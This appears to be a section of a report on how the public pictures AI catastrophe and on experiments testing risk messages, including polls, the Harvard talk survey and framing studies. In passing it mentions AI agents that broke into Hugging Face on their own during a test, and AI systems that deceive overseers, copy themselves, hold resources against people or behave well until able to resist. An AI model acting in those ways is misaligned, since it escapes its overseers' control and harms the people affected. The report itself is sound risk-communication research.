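Two September polls came closer to asking about particular ways AI could cause harm. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News asked about the two separately. *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others.

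Two months after AI agents had broken into a company by themselves, Americans still worried more about human misuse. This is reasonable, since the July agents did little damage compared with what a hostile government or terrorist group might attempt. But neither poll's question had been asked before, so there is no way to tell whether the 33 percent is higher than it would have been in June.

None of these questions mentions a biological weapon, an attack on infrastructure, or an AI system that copies itself or collects passwords. Someone who told Quinnipiac they feared autonomous agents might have been picturing the Hugging Face break-in or a robot uprising. News coverage has at least made the expert scenarios easier to come across. Axios, for instance, explained the September warnings by describing AI-assisted biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure, and systems that deceive their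 overseers and copy themselves.

To find out whether any of this has changed how people picture an AI disaster, a pollster could repeat an open question from before July 2026, such as the one Elsey and Moss asked in Britain, and also ask people to explain how the extinction would happen. If more people named AI but still wrote only "AI" or "robots", the events would have brought the danger to mind for more people without making them more familiar with how it could happen.

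## What to tell the public: arguments and message experiments

People who want the public to take AI catastrophe seriously disagree about what to say. Some would describe pathways that people seldom mention, such as an AI-assisted pandemic. Others would start from harms that already worry people, such as lost jobs. A third group argues that any AI system far more capable than humans would be dangerous, without guessing what it would do. A fourth would first dispel the image of a conscious robot. Researchers have run experiments relevant to each approach, but none tested whether people could better explain afterwards how a catastrophe might happen.

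### Describing the pathways people leave out

Under the mental models approach, a message should cover what people need to know for their decisions and don't already know. AI-assisted pandemics and attacks on power grids seem to qualify. Few people bring them up, but the voters who read about them in 2023 did not dismiss them, so communicators may be able to inform people about these risks without first overcoming disbelief.

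A pathway also gives people something to act on. In Freethink's *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, a professor of AI complained in 2023 that the extinction warnings left readers with "a generic sense of alarm" and no actions to take. Someone who knows that an attacker might order synthetic DNA can see the point of a law that makes DNA companies check their customers, whereas a general call to reduce the risk from AI doesn't suggest any particular law.

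Householders could test for radon with a kit, but almost nobody can protect their own home from an engineered pathogen, so most of the decisions are about which laws and candidates to support. The message can therefore be much shorter, because a voter needs to know who might do the harm, where somebody could stop them and how sure the specialists are, but not how anyone makes a virus.

One objection is that a detailed story can feel more likely than it is. Each added detail makes a story easier to imagine but can never make it more probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this error in a 1982 experiment with professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would break off relations. The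 second group gave higher estimates, even though an invasion and a break in relations together cannot be more likely than a break in relations alone.

Here is the same problem in a story about AI, with invented numbers.

| Part of the story | Chance, if everything above it happens | Chance of the whole story so far |
|---|---|---|
| A group sets out to start a pandemic | 40% | 40% |
| An AI system gives the group useful help | 50% | 20% |
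| The group makes a pathogen that works | 10% | 2% |
| The outbreak escapes control and kills millions | 50% | 1% |
| The group is a cult that works in a disused brewery | 5% | 0.05% |

A reader who finds each of the first four steps believable may think the whole story fairly likely, but its probability is only 1 percent. Including the brewery makes the scene easier to picture but the story twenty times less likely. An honest communicator would leave it out and draw attention to the third step, the least likely of the four that matter.

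Readers can also make the opposite mistake of treating the 1 percent as the total risk, when it is the chance of one story and there may be others. If there were ten separate routes to disaster, each with a 1 percent chance and all independent, the chance of at least one happening would be nearly 10 percent. Somebody who heard all ten stories and correctly judged each one far-fetched would still be wrong to conclude that there was nothing to worry about. Real routes overlap, since several might depend on the same advance in AI, so the total would probably be lower.

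Detail seems to affect judgments about AI. Surveyed AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of extinction was twice as high when the question named a cause. A vivid story can also distort which risks people discuss. A specialist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that well-known books about superhuman AI contain wonderful stories, which make the subject easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk.

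Biological detail raises a different objection, that it might help an attacker. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote that his side had become aware of biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. So a public warning can do harm even without instructions, particularly if it stresses how easy an attack would be. Such a claim would also be less accurate, because many specialists think the laboratory work is hard. A communicator can say that the work is hard, that AI may be making it easier and that experts disagree about how much, without naming a pathogen or a method.

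The drawback is that a skeptic can fairly ask exactly how the attack would work, and an expert may know a good answer that she shouldn't publish. The skeptic then has to take her word for it. This is less of a problem for other pathways. Anyone can describe in full, for example, how an office's staff could hand their decisions to AI and forget how to make them.

### Starting from jobs and children

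Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns should start from harms people already recognize. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would lead people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

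Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also scored very well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups.

This method forces people to choose, which stops them from calling everything important, and it shows how strongly they preferred some messages to others. But the scores are only relative, and they could have been the same whether all 18 messages made people keener to sign a petition or none did. Participants also had no actual petition to sign, so the test measured only which messages they thought would move them. It did not measure concern, knowledge of pathways or support for any particular policy.

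Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. Mental health did badly largely because of one line, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning people picked the other two messages as best and worst about equally often. Existential risk might have done better with different messages.

The choice of messages matters more because the people who devised the test were already arguing for a campaign about everyday harms, and the test supports their argument. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public over AI, one for Blue State, a communications agency, and one for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They would also like AI regulation to cover catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious motive to make existential risk come last.

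Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these explains reactions to AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they use as an example, also counts against them because it changed opinion despite being about mass death. They reply that many people in 1983 could still remember bombed cities. But the film also showed how the disaster would happen and to whom, so its success could equally support describing a pathway.

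Lack of concern doesn't seem to be the reason existential risk scored badly. In the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey of June 2025, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60 percent about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in various polls about 60 percent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. People may be equally worried about two things but more willing to sign a petition about one of them. Even worry about jobs may not lead to much action, because people in the focus groups rarely saw the threat to their own work as a political issue and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

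#### Whether extinction warnings distract people

Many critics also prefer to emphasize familiar harms because they think talk of extinction draws attention away from them. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a well-known example, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about either existential threats, current harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the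 style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about current harms.

| Effect of existential headlines on views of current harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
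|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall in impact looks like distraction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple hypotheses and did not recur in the larger third experiment. People in that experiment thought current harms much more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

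Hoes and Gilardi's article concentrates on perceived risk, measured as capability, likelihood and impact, though some of the experiments also asked about petitions and policy. They did not ask how people thought AI would cause a catastrophe. The result is good evidence that one kind of worry doesn't crowd out the other in a reader's mind within a few minutes. A legislature or a research funder is different because it has to choose how to spend limited time and money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, points out that the experiments leave open whether one worry crowds out the other in such institutions.

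#### Whether familiar harms lead to the right policies

A campaign about jobs or children could succeed without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Neither retraining programs nor an age limit on chatbots would hinder a bioterrorist. Trippenbach and colleagues recognize this danger but argue that some remedies can serve both purposes. Public anger about teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. A government that adopted these measures to address one harm could then use them against others. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became a single environmental agenda.

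This could happen, depending on how the law is written. An auditor who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm will not find out whether it can help with virology unless the law requires that test too. A law that covered only chatbots on sale would also miss some of the danger. It would not have applied to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they were taking part in an internal test.

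Familiar harms are a natural starting point for only one of the experts' pathways, gradual disempowerment. It begins with people losing jobs, skills and influence, so a campaign about work would describe its early stages. For the other pathways, a communicator would eventually have to bring up something unfamiliar, such as pathogens, and people who had joined a campaign to protect their jobs might reasonably ask how it was related.

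### Warning about powerful AI without naming a route

Some people think it is a mistake to describe any particular route to catastrophe. They often compare the situation to chess, where a beginner can be almost certain of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move, since predicting the moves would take a grandmaster's skill. They argue that people can likewise know they would lose a conflict with a far more capable AI without knowing how. They add that any route they described would probably be wrong, and that critics would spend their time refuting it.

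This approach avoids two of the problems with detailed stories. It doesn't make one route seem more likely than it is, and it doesn't give terrorists useful information.

But the chess comparison assumes that both players start with the same pieces. A grandmaster who started with only a king could not win, however well he played. An argument from capability therefore also needs an account of what the AI would start with and what it could get. Much of the disagreement between RAND and the Existential Risk Observatory was about these two questions, which the theory of resource acquisition is meant to help answer.

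The professor writing in Freethink thought that those who warn of extinction should have to explain how it would happen. He accepted that weapons made with AI were a real concern, but could not see how the other dangers listed by the Center for AI Safety, such as manipulated news, would wipe out a whole species. He also recalled that US senators had twice asked Sam Altman for his worst-case scenario, and that Altman had eventually answered only that the technology could "cause significant harm to the world". People who already doubt AI companies are unlikely to find that convincing. When a warning doesn't explain how AI would cause a catastrophe, readers are also left to imagine it for themselves, and many will picture a robot from a film.

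#### The Harvard event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports on an audience that heard the case at length. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard on March 11, 2026, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then asked him questions and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

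About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed a survey before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent.

The change was smaller than it looks, because 61 percent of the people gave the same answer both times. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. People who had heard little about the subject before changed their estimates most. Of these 15 people, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

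People who choose to attend a talk with that title are not typical of the public. Before the talk, the audience's median estimate was about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey, and 93 percent of the audience already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The study also had no comparison group, and one of the two people reporting the results was the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these weaknesses, including the possibility that people felt some pressure to give higher answers after the talk.

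They measured perceived risk, confidence and whether people thought the problem deserved priority. They did not ask what people now expected an AI to do, so the results don't show whether the newcomers had learned a way AI could cause catastrophe or had only become more worried.

#### The Existential Risk Observatory's tests

The Observatory has tested how articles and videos about extinction from AI affect people. In its first study, which Otto (2023) introduces in *Paper Summary*, Alexia Georgiadis tested such messages on Americans and Dutch people. In a follow-up, people rated their concern from 0 to 10 before and after seeing news articles or videos. Median concern rose by more than 2.5 points for an item from The Economist. The researchers thought this might be because people trusted the source.

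A rise of 2.5 points is large compared with the effects that Hoes and Gilardi found, but the designs were very different. The Observatory compared the same people before and after a single item about the danger, which makes it easy for participants to guess what the researcher is interested in. Hoes and Gilardi compared separate groups, whose members rated the risks only after reading.

The Existential Risk Observatory counts survey respondents as aware of AI risk if they include AI, robots or computers among three possible causes of extinction, even if they have no idea what these would do. The share of US respondents who met this criterion rose from about 7 percent in its early study to 24 percent in a later survey of 300 people, which suggests that more Americans now connect AI with extinction.

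#### A set of alarming articles

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. One passage said that AI's capabilities might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence was too weak to show whether they had changed their views on whether humans would lose control of AI, the belief closest to a pathway to catastrophe.

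The change in views of AI's effect on society was very clear. The result on safety testing is less certain, because people answered different questions about it before and after reading, which could explain some of the difference. Nobody followed up to see whether either change lasted.

### Correcting the picture of a conscious robot

Some people dismiss AI risk because computers have no feelings, and others fear it because they think computers will develop them. Correcting the assumption that AI needs feelings to be dangerous could help both groups think about the dangers that experts describe, but it may only reassure people.

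The FrameWorks Institute recommends defining AI as a computer program that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that "it isn't aware or conscious like humans are". People in its pilot survey answered nine questions about AI before and after reading one of five definitions. Two definitions reduced respondents' emphasis on sentience the most. One explicitly stated that AI lacks consciousness, but the other described AI only as a computer process for identifying patterns in data, so communicators may not need to mention consciousness.

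Each participant read one definition, and about 50 people read each. There was no comparison group that read nothing, so some of the change might have come from answering the same questions twice.

Three larger survey experiments, with 7,867 people, did include such a group. Explaining how people choose the data, design the system and check the results reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans by about 4 percent in one version and 6 percent in another. Only one of these effects was statistically significant by the usual standard. The institute also measured how much people cared about bias in AI and whether they supported regulation, but the charts supporting its recommendations show changes in beliefs about bias and human involvement. It did not measure what people knew about how AI could cause a catastrophe or how likely they thought one was.

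The recommendations came out in March 2026, but the evidence is much older. The FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement says the three survey experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023, though another passage says testing began in December 2022. The focus groups met in August 2023, and the last interviews were in August 2024. Most of the numbers therefore come from people who had never used a chatbot like today's, or had only just begun to. People who now talk to one every day may be harder to persuade that it is just a process for finding patterns.

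One of the institute's sample messages, that a human is needed to interpret an AI system's results and act on them, is also out of date. Taken literally, it is contradicted by the July attack on Hugging Face.

FrameWorks wanted people to think about bias in policing and health care, so it was a good result for FrameWorks when the definition reassured them about a takeover. But the result is worrying for anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe, because the people who were reassured seem to have been left with no other reason to think AI is dangerous.

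So a correction has to replace the belief it removes. A communicator might say that an AI system can do great harm without feelings or a body if it or its user has a harmful aim and it has access to something important. None of these experiments tested a message like that. Until someone does, the recommended definition seems a poor choice for talking about catastrophe, even if it works well for its original purpose.

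A gentler way to correct the picture would be to avoid human-like words. Hou and colleagues tested this too, in the main part of their experiment. They had 718 people read seven or eight pages about AI, written with or without such language. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Combining the results for language models and recommendation systems, the researchers found evidence of little or no difference on 12 of 13 measures, including fear of losing control. The result for the other measure was inconclusive.

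This result doesn't contradict FrameWorks, because leaving out the word "think" is a much weaker intervention than telling people that AI isn't conscious. It suggests that scientists who are very careful with such words should not expect one article to change anybody's mind. Years of reading might have a larger effect, which this experiment could not detect.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

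| Experiment | Concern or perceived risk | Policy or action | Knowledge of pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Petitions and policy, in some experiments | No |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | No | Which message would prompt action | No |
| FrameWorks Institute | About bias in AI, not catastrophe | Support for regulation | No |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Yes | Support for a pause, in the follow-up | Only whether people name AI |
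| Kestin and Soares | Yes | Whether the risk deserves priority | No |
| Hou and colleagues | Yes | No | No |

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only the pathway to catastrophe and keeps the rest of the message the same. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about weapons of mass destruction scored higher than those about existential risk, which might mean that it helps to name how the catastrophe would happen. But the two themes also differ in how many people would die, and the researchers suspect that worries about world events raised the scores of the weapons messages.

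Katja Grace's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024) describes what she calls a "casual little survey" of Americans' reactions to arguments that she and Nathan Young had written up. The survey compared arguments for AI risk, which can differ in many ways besides the pathway to catastrophe.

A better experiment would give each participant one of four texts, all the same length, about a disaster that kills two million people. In the first, terrorists use AI to help make a pathogen. In the second, AI agents shut down a power grid and keep it down. In the third, an AI system copies itself beyond its developer's control and then causes the disaster. The fourth says only that a very capable AI was responsible. Participants would then explain in their own words how AI could cause a catastrophe, estimate how likely that is, and choose among policies that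 each address a different pathway. They would answer the same questions again a month later.

The four approaches predict different results. If describing pathways works as its supporters hope, people who read about the pathogen should be more supportive of screening DNA orders than the other readers, not just more frightened. If the route doesn't matter, people who read the vague version should be just as worried and just as willing to support limits on very capable systems. Adding a fifth text, about job losses, would show whether that subject increases support for any policy that addresses catastrophe.

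The study would not be expensive. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in support from 50 to 60 percent, the researchers would need about 400 people in each group, or 2,000 for all five texts. Writing versions that differ only in the pathway would be harder. Most people remember a pandemic, but few have lived through a long power failure, so the pathogen version might win more support for reasons unrelated to AI.

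### Whether the public may be right

All four approaches assume that the public has something to learn from the experts, but the experts may be the ones worrying about the wrong things.

There is a good case for this. People can observe harm to jobs and relationships, and the spread of false information, without imagining a chain of unlikely steps. Families have already lost children in cases they connect with chatbots. AI researchers also seldom put extinction first when asked an open question, and some of the experts who put it first work for companies that sell AI. In Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender objected that too many publications about AI come from corporate laboratories, or from academic groups that receive a disproportionate amount of industry money, and that much of this work is not reproducible.

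A company might exaggerate a danger to make its product look powerful, or play it down to avoid regulation. These incentives are a reason to check company claims, but they don't show that the claims are false. The outside researchers who examined the records of the July break-in found much the same thing as OpenAI did, and the two accounts together are more convincing than either alone.

Experts could also learn from what the public worries about. In the Seismic Foundation's survey, 60 percent of people were concerned about AI's effect on relationships, but the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic have no threshold for it. This effect might also matter for catastrophe. RAND's team thought an AI would need to persuade people to help it, and someone deeply attached to an AI companion could be easier to persuade, or might oppose switching it off. This link is only a conjecture, but specialists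 in weapons and software could easily overlook it.

Some of the disagreement is about facts, and new evidence should change people's minds. People who think AI-assisted biological attacks are far-fetched should reconsider if a large randomized trial with current models finds that beginners complete the laboratory work much more often with AI, and people who think such attacks are likely should reconsider if several such trials, with successive generations of models, find no benefit. People should also update their views if an AI system manages to keep its own money and computers for weeks while people try to take them away, or if capable systems repeatedly have every chance to do so and don't.

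This is harder for people who believe a dangerous system would behave well until it was strong enough to resist. They count bad behavior as evidence of danger but can't count good behavior as much evidence of safety. To be fair to the other side, they need to say in advance what would reassure them. One possibility is a method that lets researchers read a system's goals directly and has already caught systems that developers deliberately trained to hide something.

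Skeptics who say that nobody has shown an AI doing real harm by itself, and then dismiss the July break-in because nobody died, should likewise say what smaller event would count as evidence. If they will accept only a catastrophe, the evidence will come too late to be useful.

No experiment can settle how much a small chance of millions of deaths should weigh against harm happening to people now. A voter who has heard about every pathway, and believes the experts' probabilities, may still want the government to deal with jobs first.
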